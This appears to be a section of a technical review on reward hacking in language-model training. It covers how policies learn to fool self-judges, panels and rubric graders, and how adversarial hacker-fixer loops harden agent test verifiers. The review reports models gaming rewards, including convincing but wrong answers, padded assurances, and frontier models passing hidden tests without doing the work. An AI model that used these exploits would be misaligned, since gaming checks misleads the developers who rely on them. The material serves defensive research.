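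A language model used as a verifier can draw on knowledge from its earlier training. It may also be able to search the web, or spend more computation on checking an answer than the policy spent on producing it. Using that computation to solve the problem again can help, because the rules of arithmetic, for example, exclude most possible answers. Further calculation on the verdicts alone would be useless, since identical records give identical results.

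The impossibility results still hold if the verifier rejects some correct answers, because more correctness rules then fit the record. The guarantee for audits does not, because accepted errors could become rarer while overall correctness falls if the policy also produces fewer of the correct answers that the verifier rejects.

Self-labelling can work if the model's judgement contains reliable information that did not already go into the answer. The judgement may lack such information when the same model also wrote the answer.

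### How a shared error grows

Training a model on its own judgments strengthens whichever answer it already gives most often. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer, "142 minutes", in 60% of its attempts and "195 minutes" in the rest, and as a judge accepts each answer as often as it gives it. If each round of training multiplies each answer's share by its acceptance rate and rescales the shares to total 100%, the wrong answer's share rises from 60% to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. If 142 had been the right answer, the same three rounds would have raised the model's accuracy from 60% to 96%.

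*More Convincing, Not More Correct* studied a similar process on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school mathematics problems. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered each training question four times and judged its own answers without a reference answer. It was then trained to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. To keep accuracy low, the experiment required the model to answer without reasoning first. After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its test answers, up from 72%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

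The policy and the judge were the same model, so the judge might have become more lenient. To check this, the paper used a frozen copy of the initial model to judge wrong answers from before and after a round of training. The copy accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. They were shorter and neatly laid out, but the arithmetic was wrong. When exact match with the true answer replaced the judge as the reward, the gap between the pass rate and accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy rose by three points.

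Judges that had played no part in the training were also taken in:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| First three judges, unanimous | 44% | 55% |

After training, the three judges unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers. They would have accepted about 497 if their mistakes had been independent, so most of the panel's failure comes from each judge accepting so many of these answers on its own. Using the panel's unanimous verdict as the reward did not help. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 41% to 73% for the panel and from 56% to 85% for a larger judge outside it.

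With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, such drift appeared in only three of five runs. The policy's error rate also limits how large the gap between pass rate and accuracy can grow, because the gap cannot exceed that rate. When the Qwen model could reason before answering, its initial accuracy on a related set of problems was 84%, and the gap after training was only about nine points.

The judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, compared with 72% when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution. The judge solved 93% of the problems when it worked them out, so the independent information came from computation that the policy had not been allowed to do. When used as a training reward, a version in which the judge never saw the policy's answer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy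 stayed flat. The method also needs a capable judge. On programming problems, it helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter one worse.

### Majority votes as labels

A model can also label its answers by vote. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) treats the most common answer to a question as correct and rewards every attempt that matches it. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting failure the "consensus trap".

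Suppose 32 attempts at the film question produce four answers of "142 minutes", two of "195 minutes", which is correct, and 26 various other wrong answers. The majority label is wrong, yet 26 of the 32 rewards are right, because the other wrong answers earn 0. Training then makes "142 minutes" more common. Suppose 28 attempts now give that answer, two say "195 minutes" and two give other wrong answers. Only two rewards are then right. In a TTRL run with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to about 80%, while the share of questions with a correct majority answer stayed near 70%.

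*CoVerRL* has the same model act as a verifier that can overrule the vote:

1. The policy attempts a question 32 times, and the most common answer becomes the provisional label.
2. The verifier judges up to eight of the solutions that reach this answer. The program drops the question unless the verifier accepts more than half of them.
3. The verifier trains on its judgements of these solutions, with "correct" as the target. It also trains on an equal number of judgements of a solution with the rarest answer, with "wrong" as the target.
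4. Where the verifier finds an error, the policy revises the solution. The model then trains on answering, judging and revising together.

Some of the verifier's training labels are wrong because the majority answer is sometimes wrong. But if majority answers are right more often than the rarest ones, the labels are informative on average. The verifier reads the reasoning as well as the answer, so it can learn from easier questions what a sound solution looks like and then reject a popular but unsound one. The independent information comes from the assumption that majorities are usually right, which rules out the reversed rule in Moya and colleagues' proof. In the run with the Qwen3 model, about 75% of majority labels were right at the start. The labels would be much less informative on a subject where most attempts share the same misconception.

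Across three small models and four benchmarks, *CoVerRL* beat TTRL by an average of 4.7 to 5.9 percentage points when the model could revise its answer once. On first answers, the gain was 2.7 to 3.8 points.

Pan, Yan and colleagues also report that the models became much better at judging their own work. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy as a verifier rose from 54.0% to 86.5% on a set of mathematics problems. If this figure refers to each model's own answers, as the term "self-verification" suggests, part of the rise comes from better answers. In that case, a verifier that accepted everything would have improved from about 50% to 77%, because the policy's accuracy rose by that much. Scores on the mathematics part of RewardBench, a fixed test for judges, are better evidence, and the same model's score rose from 49.7 to 60.9. During training, the smaller Qwen3 verifier went from catching about 22% of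 wrong majority answers to nearly 50%, while discarding only about 5% of correct ones.

Experiments with parts of the method removed show where the gain came from. The table gives average scores for the Qwen3 model:

| Version | First answer | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| TTRL (majority vote only) | 33.1% | 33.0% |
| Verifier frozen | 33.4% | 33.5% |
| Verifier trained, but no filtering of votes | 34.6% | 36.8% |
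| Complete *CoVerRL* | 36.9% | 38.7% |

A frozen verifier was hardly better than no verifier. But filtering the votes accounts for only about two of the 5.7 points gained after revision, and much of the rest seems to come from training in judging and revising. The roles share weights, as in the self-improving search agent, so the verifier may not have been truly frozen.

Training a verifier on majority votes can also ruin it. When the researchers combined majority-vote labels with an existing method that did not balance right and wrong examples, the verifier learned to reject nearly everything. The policy's accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to almost zero. That version also used a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, so the imbalance may not be the only cause.

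### One model as player and referee

*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives self-judgement a firmer basis by combining it with outside labels. It trains a single model on three kinds of data. For mathematics and coding problems, a rule checks the model's answers. For sets of responses that people or other AI models have already ranked, the model earns a reward for reproducing the ranking. For open-ended instructions, the model writes eight responses and scores them itself, and the scores serve as rewards. The first 100 training steps leave out the open-ended instructions so that the model learns to judge before it depends on its own judgement.

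With Qwen2.5-7B, this method scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, compared with 42.24 for a policy trained with a separate, frozen generative reward model. Both judges learned from the same collection of rankings, whereas the frozen judge lacked outside labels in most of the comparisons with co-training. However, the unified model also trained on the ranking task itself, which may have improved its answers directly. GPT-4o graded the test, and the paper does not audit whether the policy learned to exploit its own scoring.

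The paper also reports a better verifier, which scored 85.15 on RewardBench compared with 83.55 for the separate reward model. But that version was trained without open-ended instructions, so it never learned from its own verdicts. Its advantage came from training on rule-checked problems as well as rankings. A version trained on self-judged instructions and rule-checked problems, but no rankings, scored only 62.39, not far above the untrained model's 57.22. Lu and colleagues conclude that a base model's own verdicts are not enough to make it a reliable judge.

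### Expert labels first, then extra checking

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, let a verifier label its own training data, but only after mathematicians had taught it to grade. Their policy writes proofs in ordinary language, for which there is often no final answer to compare. Experts scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier then trained with this reward:

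reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

Like *AdvancedMathBench*, the system has a meta-verifier, which checks whether the flaws reported in the verifier's analyses are real. The team trained it on experts' grades of such analyses. When they added its feedback to the reward, the meta-verifier's own average rating of the analyses' quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

As the policy improved, its mistakes became subtler and grading took the experts longer. The team therefore automated the labels:

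1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of a new proof.
2. The meta-verifier examines each analysis that reports a flaw several times, and the majority decides whether the flaw is real.
3. If enough of the lowest-scoring analyses hold up, the proof gets that lowest score. If no reported flaw holds up, it gets 1. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to experts.

The procedure can produce better labels than the verifier's usual verdicts because confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. Suppose a single analysis finds a flaw 20% of the time. If the analyses err independently, at least one of 16 will find it 97% of the time. Training on the resulting labels teaches the verifier to find, in a single analysis, flaws that previously took many analyses to find.

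If the verifier never detects a flaw in a proof, however many attempts it makes, the proof gets a score of 1 and becomes an example that trains the verifier to accept the same flaw again. The policy starts each round from the verifier's weights, so it may well miss the flaw too.

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and in quality checks the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement. The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Experts graded these proofs, so the policy had learned more than how to satisfy its verifier. None of the experiments compares the self-labelled verifier with a frozen one, so they don't show how much the automatic labels contributed.

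### A metric built on ten labelled examples

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, tested how few outside labels a system needs. Their agent improves by writing and revising skills, which it reuses on later tasks. A second process combines small detectors, each for one kind of fault, into the metric that scores the agent's work. It selects combinations that agree with the labels on ten reference examples, and also uses the consensus on unlabelled outputs. A separate set of labelled examples, which the process never reads, serves as an audit.

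On programming, database queries and report writing, the agent improved 88% to 110% as much with the evolved metric as it did with true labels or the best available rubric.

Ten examples alone are a weak test. A metric that is wrong 26% of the time would still get all ten right in about 5% of cases, so a search through 100 such metrics would turn up about five that look perfect. The separate audit is meant to catch them. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues removed the safeguards based on labelled examples, the metric collapsed into a detector that found nothing useful. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of self-improving systems, cites these experiments as evidence that better skills do not prove the metric valid. A team that watches only the agent's progress could therefore miss the collapse.

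Even with the safeguards, the agent's skills came to exploit the rubric for reports. An independent judge flagged the problem, and adding one detector fixed it. A judge that was given the task then preferred the new reports to the originals in 77% of the comparisons it decided.

### Audits that share the judge's bias

An audit by another language model can fail if the auditor makes the same mistakes as the training judge. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, describe the size of the resulting error:

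audited gain − true gain = shared fraction × growth in the training judge's bias

Suppose the training judge overrates a system's answers by 5 points at the start and by 25 at the end. An auditor that shares half of this bias will overstate the improvement by 10 points, even on new questions. An auditor from another developer may still share some of the bias, as the Llama and Gemma judges of the mathematics answers showed.

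Retraining the judge also makes scores from different rounds hard to compare, because the scoring standard changes. Scores may rise because the answers are better or because the new judge scores more leniently. Scoring the same labelled answers with each new judge and its predecessor would help to distinguish the two.

Chen and colleagues also reviewed 90 studies of systems described as recursively self-improving. Of these studies, 60% tested the result on tasks that were not used to select changes, but only 22% repeated the whole process and audited at least two of the runs. A language model did most of the initial coding. Among the studies in a random sample that a person also coded, the figures were 45% and 14%.

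To estimate the shared fraction, a team needs a grader whose errors are unrelated to the judge's, such as a program that tests the claimed property, a panel of experts or a fixed set of labelled answers.

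## Strengthening a verifier without continual retraining

Retraining a verifier throughout a run requires a steady supply of reliable labels and a second training job. A developer could instead repair the verifier once before training the policy, restrict how the policy changes, or use more or better judges. The main tests of these remedies did not include a verifier that kept training on outside labels, so they mostly compare each remedy with doing nothing.

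### Searching for a reward model's errors

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use a reward model to find responses that it misjudges. Their method, REFORM, starts from pairs of responses that people have ranked, such as a harmless and a harmful reply to the same prompt:

1. Selection: the program picks the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks correctly with the most confidence, because earlier work suggests that these influence it most.
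2. Search: a language model trained on the rankings writes a new good response. At each token, the program considers the likeliest continuations and favours those that lower the reward, while trying to keep the text fluent. A second model, trained on the reversed rankings, writes bad responses in the same way, but the program favours tokens that raise the reward.
3. Filter: the program keeps a new good response only if it scores below the original bad one, and a new bad response only if it scores above the original good one.
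4. Retraining: a new reward model trains on the original pairs plus the new ones, with the correct rankings.

The new labels rest on the assumption that a model trained to write good responses still does so when the search pushes it towards low scores. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 were used to test this assumption, but no person labelled the new pairs.

The search enlarged two datasets by about 10%. Pathmanathan and Huang then altered test responses with padding, repetition, misspellings or capital letters. On average, these changes lowered the retrained model's accuracy less than the original's, although capital letters were a partial exception. After retraining, accuracy on unaltered responses fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset (three test pairs) and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other (nine test pairs).

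These reward models were discriminative. The search scores every candidate token, so it would be very slow with a judge that writes a critique each time. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that the search cannot cover every failure. The method looks for weaknesses in the original model but does not check whether the retrained one has new ones.

A search like this may find more errors than a policy would ever exploit, and the exposure measure of Lyu and colleagues could help rank them. In their first experiments, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rewarded responses per step spread. That threshold then correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of nine runs with three other judges. But the researchers had planted the patterns, and an audit can only measure patterns that someone has thought to test.

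### Attacking and repairing the tests

Agent tasks often have a programmed verifier, such as a set of tests. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked three frontier models to pass such tests without doing the work. The models could not see the tests, yet they succeeded on 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%).

Zhong and colleagues use three language-model agents to repair the verifier's tests. The "hacker" can read the verifier's code and makes up to three attempts to cheat. The "fixer" changes the verifier to reject a successful attack. The "solver" then attempts the task honestly, and the program discards the repair if the solver fails. The cycle repeats until the hacker finds no new successful attack or a limit is reached.

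On 77 command-line tasks, repairs made with Gemini 3 Flash reduced the success rate of attacks by the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro from 39% to 17%. When the attacker received hints about exploits people had described, the rate fell only from 50% to 39%. The repairs also reduced the share of honest attempts that passed, from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one statistics task, the new tests rejected a legitimate change to the objective. A policy trained on these tests would get no reward for some correct solutions.

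A second experiment, on writing fast code for graphics processors, shows why the solver matters. To save compute, the researchers checked each repair against a single reference solution instead of having a solver attempt the task. The final verifier blocked every attack in the evaluation, but it also rejected every honest attempt. After they relaxed two defences, 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts passed and the attacks still failed. The attacks came from a fixed collection, so this result does not cover an attacker that adapts to the repaired verifier.

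Some tasks have no adequate test. For example, secure deletion and ordinary deletion can leave a system in the same visible state, so no check of that state can tell them apart.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) develops the method further. Its audit reports 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860 (22%). Both audits found 3,632 successful cheating sessions, so the higher figure probably comes from counting tasks differently rather than from better attackers.

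The new method first moves the verifier to a separate environment and copies only the agent's output there. Each repair must then pass a review, and the repaired verifier must accept a collection of known honest solutions and allow a new honest attempt to succeed. The table shows how Claude Opus 5 performed on 102 command-line tasks after the weaker GPT-5.6-Luna repaired the verifiers.

| Verifier | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed, code hidden | Attacks that succeed, code visible |
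|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate environment only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| One repair, with checks | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| One repair, without checks | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| Up to 15 rounds, with checks | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

The single repair used up to 15 successful attacks that the hacker had collected beforehand. Repeated rounds worked better because each repair gave the hacker a new target. Zeng and colleagues mainly compared the repeated rounds with the single repair without checks. The single repair with checks is a fairer comparison because it preserves honest work about as well as the repeated rounds do. The advantage of repetition is larger in that comparison (20 points instead of 9 when the code is visible).

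This is good evidence that one round of repair is not enough. But all 15 rounds took place before any policy trained on the verifier, so they do not show that updates during training are necessary. Zeng and colleagues leave the effect on reinforcement learning to future work. Their attackers were also told to cheat, whereas training reinforces exploits that a policy happens to produce. The policy might miss an exploit that a deliberate attacker finds, or, over many thousands of attempts, find one that the attacker missed.

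Both studies mostly concern programmed verifiers, which a fixer can repair by changing a line of code. Repairing a judge's prompt or weights could alter its verdicts on unrelated answers, so the results may not apply to judges.

### A penalty for moving away

Another approach leaves the verifier alone and keeps the policy close to its initial version, for which the developers presumably tested the verifier. The usual method subtracts a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

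objective = average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the current policy gives answer y, π₀(y) is the initial policy's probability, and the sum covers all possible answers. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

The earlier example of the search agent, where training increased a parameter t that controlled how much documentation it wrote, shows why β is hard to choose. With a KL penalty, training stops where a further increase in t would add more penalty than reward:

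| β | t at the end | Reward | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.27 | 1.8 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| 0.07 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

The middle setting is best, but the weakest penalty produces the highest reward, so a developer would need some labelled answers to find the right setting. In this example, stopping early would do everything the penalty does. Gao and colleagues found the same in their experiments.

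The penalty restricts legitimate learning because it depends on how much the policy's probabilities change, whatever the reason. Suppose the verifier is perfect and the policy gives the right answer with probability p at the start. If the policy can adjust its probabilities freely, the best it can do under the penalty is:

final probability = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 0.5, a question that the policy initially gets right 50% of the time ends at 88%, but one that starts at 5% ends at only 28%. The penalty therefore limits the policy most on the questions where it has the most room to improve.

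Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that a KL penalty can reduce accuracy. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, using a rule-based reward. It reached 52.1% accuracy without the penalty and 44.2% with it. For a model three times as large, the difference was only half a percentage point.

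### A penalty for steep rewards

Ackermann and colleagues propose a different penalty, gradient regularisation, which does not depend on the distance from the initial policy:

objective = average reward − γ × ‖gradient of the average reward‖²

The gradient measures how fast the reward changes as the policy's parameters change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is based on the idea that exploits often lie on narrow peaks in the reward. If odd formatting sharply raises a judge's score without changing the answer's meaning, the increase is probably an error. Penalising steepness steers the policy towards regions where similar answers get similar scores.

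To estimate how the steepness changes, the program calculates the gradient, shifts the weights slightly in the gradient's direction and calculates the gradient again. In one experiment this lengthened each weight update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds. Generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the total time rose by about 1%.

The table gives accuracy on grade-school mathematics. The judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that saw the true answer and gave a score from 1 to 5.

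| Policy and reward | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, rule | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, judge | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, rule | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, judge | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When the larger policy trained on the judge's scores without a penalty, its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Gradient regularisation gave the best result in every row of the table. But the policies trained on the judge's scores were still less accurate than those trained with the rule and no penalty, so the penalty did not fully make up for the weak judge. The results for the smaller policy are averages of three runs, but the paper reports no spread across runs for the larger one.

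Ackermann and colleagues warn that the penalty may favour errors that cover a broad, flat region of the reward, though they did not observe this in their experiments. For example, a judge that wrongly takes March 1994 as the date *Forrest Gump* won Best Picture will accept that answer in almost any wording, so the reward around it can be flat. The impossibility result of Moya and colleagues also applies to the penalty, because the penalty, unlike their audit correction, uses no outside labels.

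### Several judges

Averaging the scores of several judges helps if the judges make different mistakes. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), Coste and colleagues (2024) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that such ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate errors that all the members shared.

If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth this many independent judges:

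effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.56 among them. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The judges' level of agreement does not reveal their shared errors, because an error they all make leaves their disagreement unchanged.

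Afrin and Shihab also had panels of judges choose among 32 answers to each mathematics problem. Panels of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge, and none of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat a plain average. The model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, and the experiment did not train a policy on the scores.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a policy with rewards from a panel of generative judges. They first had a 4-billion-parameter model judge its own solutions to grade-school math problems, without the known answers. The reward was the log probability that the model would answer "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions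 filled up with empty assurances and repeated the final answer.

The panel consisted of the policy itself and three frozen models from other developers. Its reward was smoother, but accuracy collapsed late in training, as before. The policy had found types of answers that most of the judges accepted.

In a shorter comparison, a judge that shared the policy's changing weights led to about the same accuracy as a frozen copy of the initial model. So changing a judge's weights does not necessarily improve its rewards, at least when it isn't trained as a judge.

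Adding the known answer to some of the judge's prompts did help. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of the prompts included known answers, and declined only slightly when 1% did. This method uses outside labels without training the judge on them, which makes it a serious alternative to continual retraining.

So few labels may have been enough because the reward is the logarithm of the probability the judge assigns to "Yes". If the judge has no label and gives two unsupported answers probabilities of 0.90 and 0.99, their rewards differ by only 0.1. If it is given the correct answer and assigns 0.001 to a wrong response and 0.99 to a right one, the rewards differ by 6.9. Rentschler and Roberts do not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the labelled question has about 70 times as much influence on the update as the unlabelled one. A system that uses only rewards of 0 and 1 might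 need many more labels.

### A stronger judge

A more capable judge usually delays exploitation. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that within a family of models, policies tend to exploit weaker judges faster. It cites a study in which weakening a frozen judge also sped up exploitation.

Having the judge reason before scoring may also help. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a much larger judge gave higher peak scores to policies trained on 1.7-billion-parameter judges that reasoned first than to policies trained on judges that did not reason. Scores for both groups later fell, but less for the policies trained on reasoning judges. In creative writing, however, Raychev and colleagues found that judges that answered directly usually trained the better policy. Both studies measured quality with another language model, and a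 policy can learn answers that mislead the larger judge too.

Mahmoud and colleagues, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trained policies of different sizes against the same weak judge, GPT-4o-mini. A panel of three stronger models checked which rubric items each policy had really met. Larger policies scored higher with the panel, but the share of newly credited items that the panel rejected grew at a similar rate for all sizes. The harm was modest, with final policies scoring at most 1.81% below the best point in the run.

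The gain from a larger judge also varies. *LongR* (2026) trains policies to answer questions about long texts and uses a frozen verifier to estimate how informative each passage is. An 8-billion-parameter policy scored an average of 34.6 with a 1.7-billion-parameter verifier, 36.2 with a 4-billion-parameter one, and 36.8 with a 32-billion-parameter one. *LongR* concludes that gains level off quickly. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, however, increasing the verifier from 4 to 32 billion parameters added more (0.64 points) than increasing it from 1.7 to 4 billion (0.35 points).

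A judge's size is also a poor predictor of its specific weaknesses. The 35-billion-parameter judge, for example, accepted a lone "{". Selection error is a better basis for choosing a judge. Access to more evidence can matter as much as size, as with the judge that operated web pages in a browser.

### Comparing the costs

| Remedy | Extra computation | Outside labels | Reward changes during training |
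|---|---|---|---|
| One search and retraining | A search, then one training job | Existing human rankings | No |
| Attack and repair | Many agent sessions per task | Known honest solutions | No |
| KL penalty or gradient regularisation | Small | Some, to set the strength | No |
| Panel of judges | One verdict per judge and rollout | None | No, if all are frozen |
| Stronger judge | More per verdict | None | No |
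| Known answers in some prompts | Almost none | Answers to a few questions | No, if the judge is frozen |
| Continual retraining | A second training job throughout | Labels on current answers | Yes |

The search agent in *Rufus-Air* produces 512 rollouts per pass, so a panel of four judges would have to write 2,048 verdicts each time. If their errors were as correlated as in Afrin and Shihab's test, the four judges would be only as useful as one and a half independent ones. An audit before training takes much less compute. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 responses from each starting policy, about 5% of the number in one training run.

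Repairing a verifier before training also avoids the shifts in scoring scale that come with retraining it. In their graphics-processor experiment, Zhong and colleagues scored the same saved attempts with each version of their verifier to keep the versions comparable.

A training team could do the same. Suppose the average score falls from 0.70 in March to 0.60 in April, after an update to the judge. If the April judge gives the saved March answers an average of 0.50, the policy has improved by 0.10 on the new scale. The improvement could still come from an exploit that works only on the April judge, so the team would also need true labels for a sample of answers from both months.
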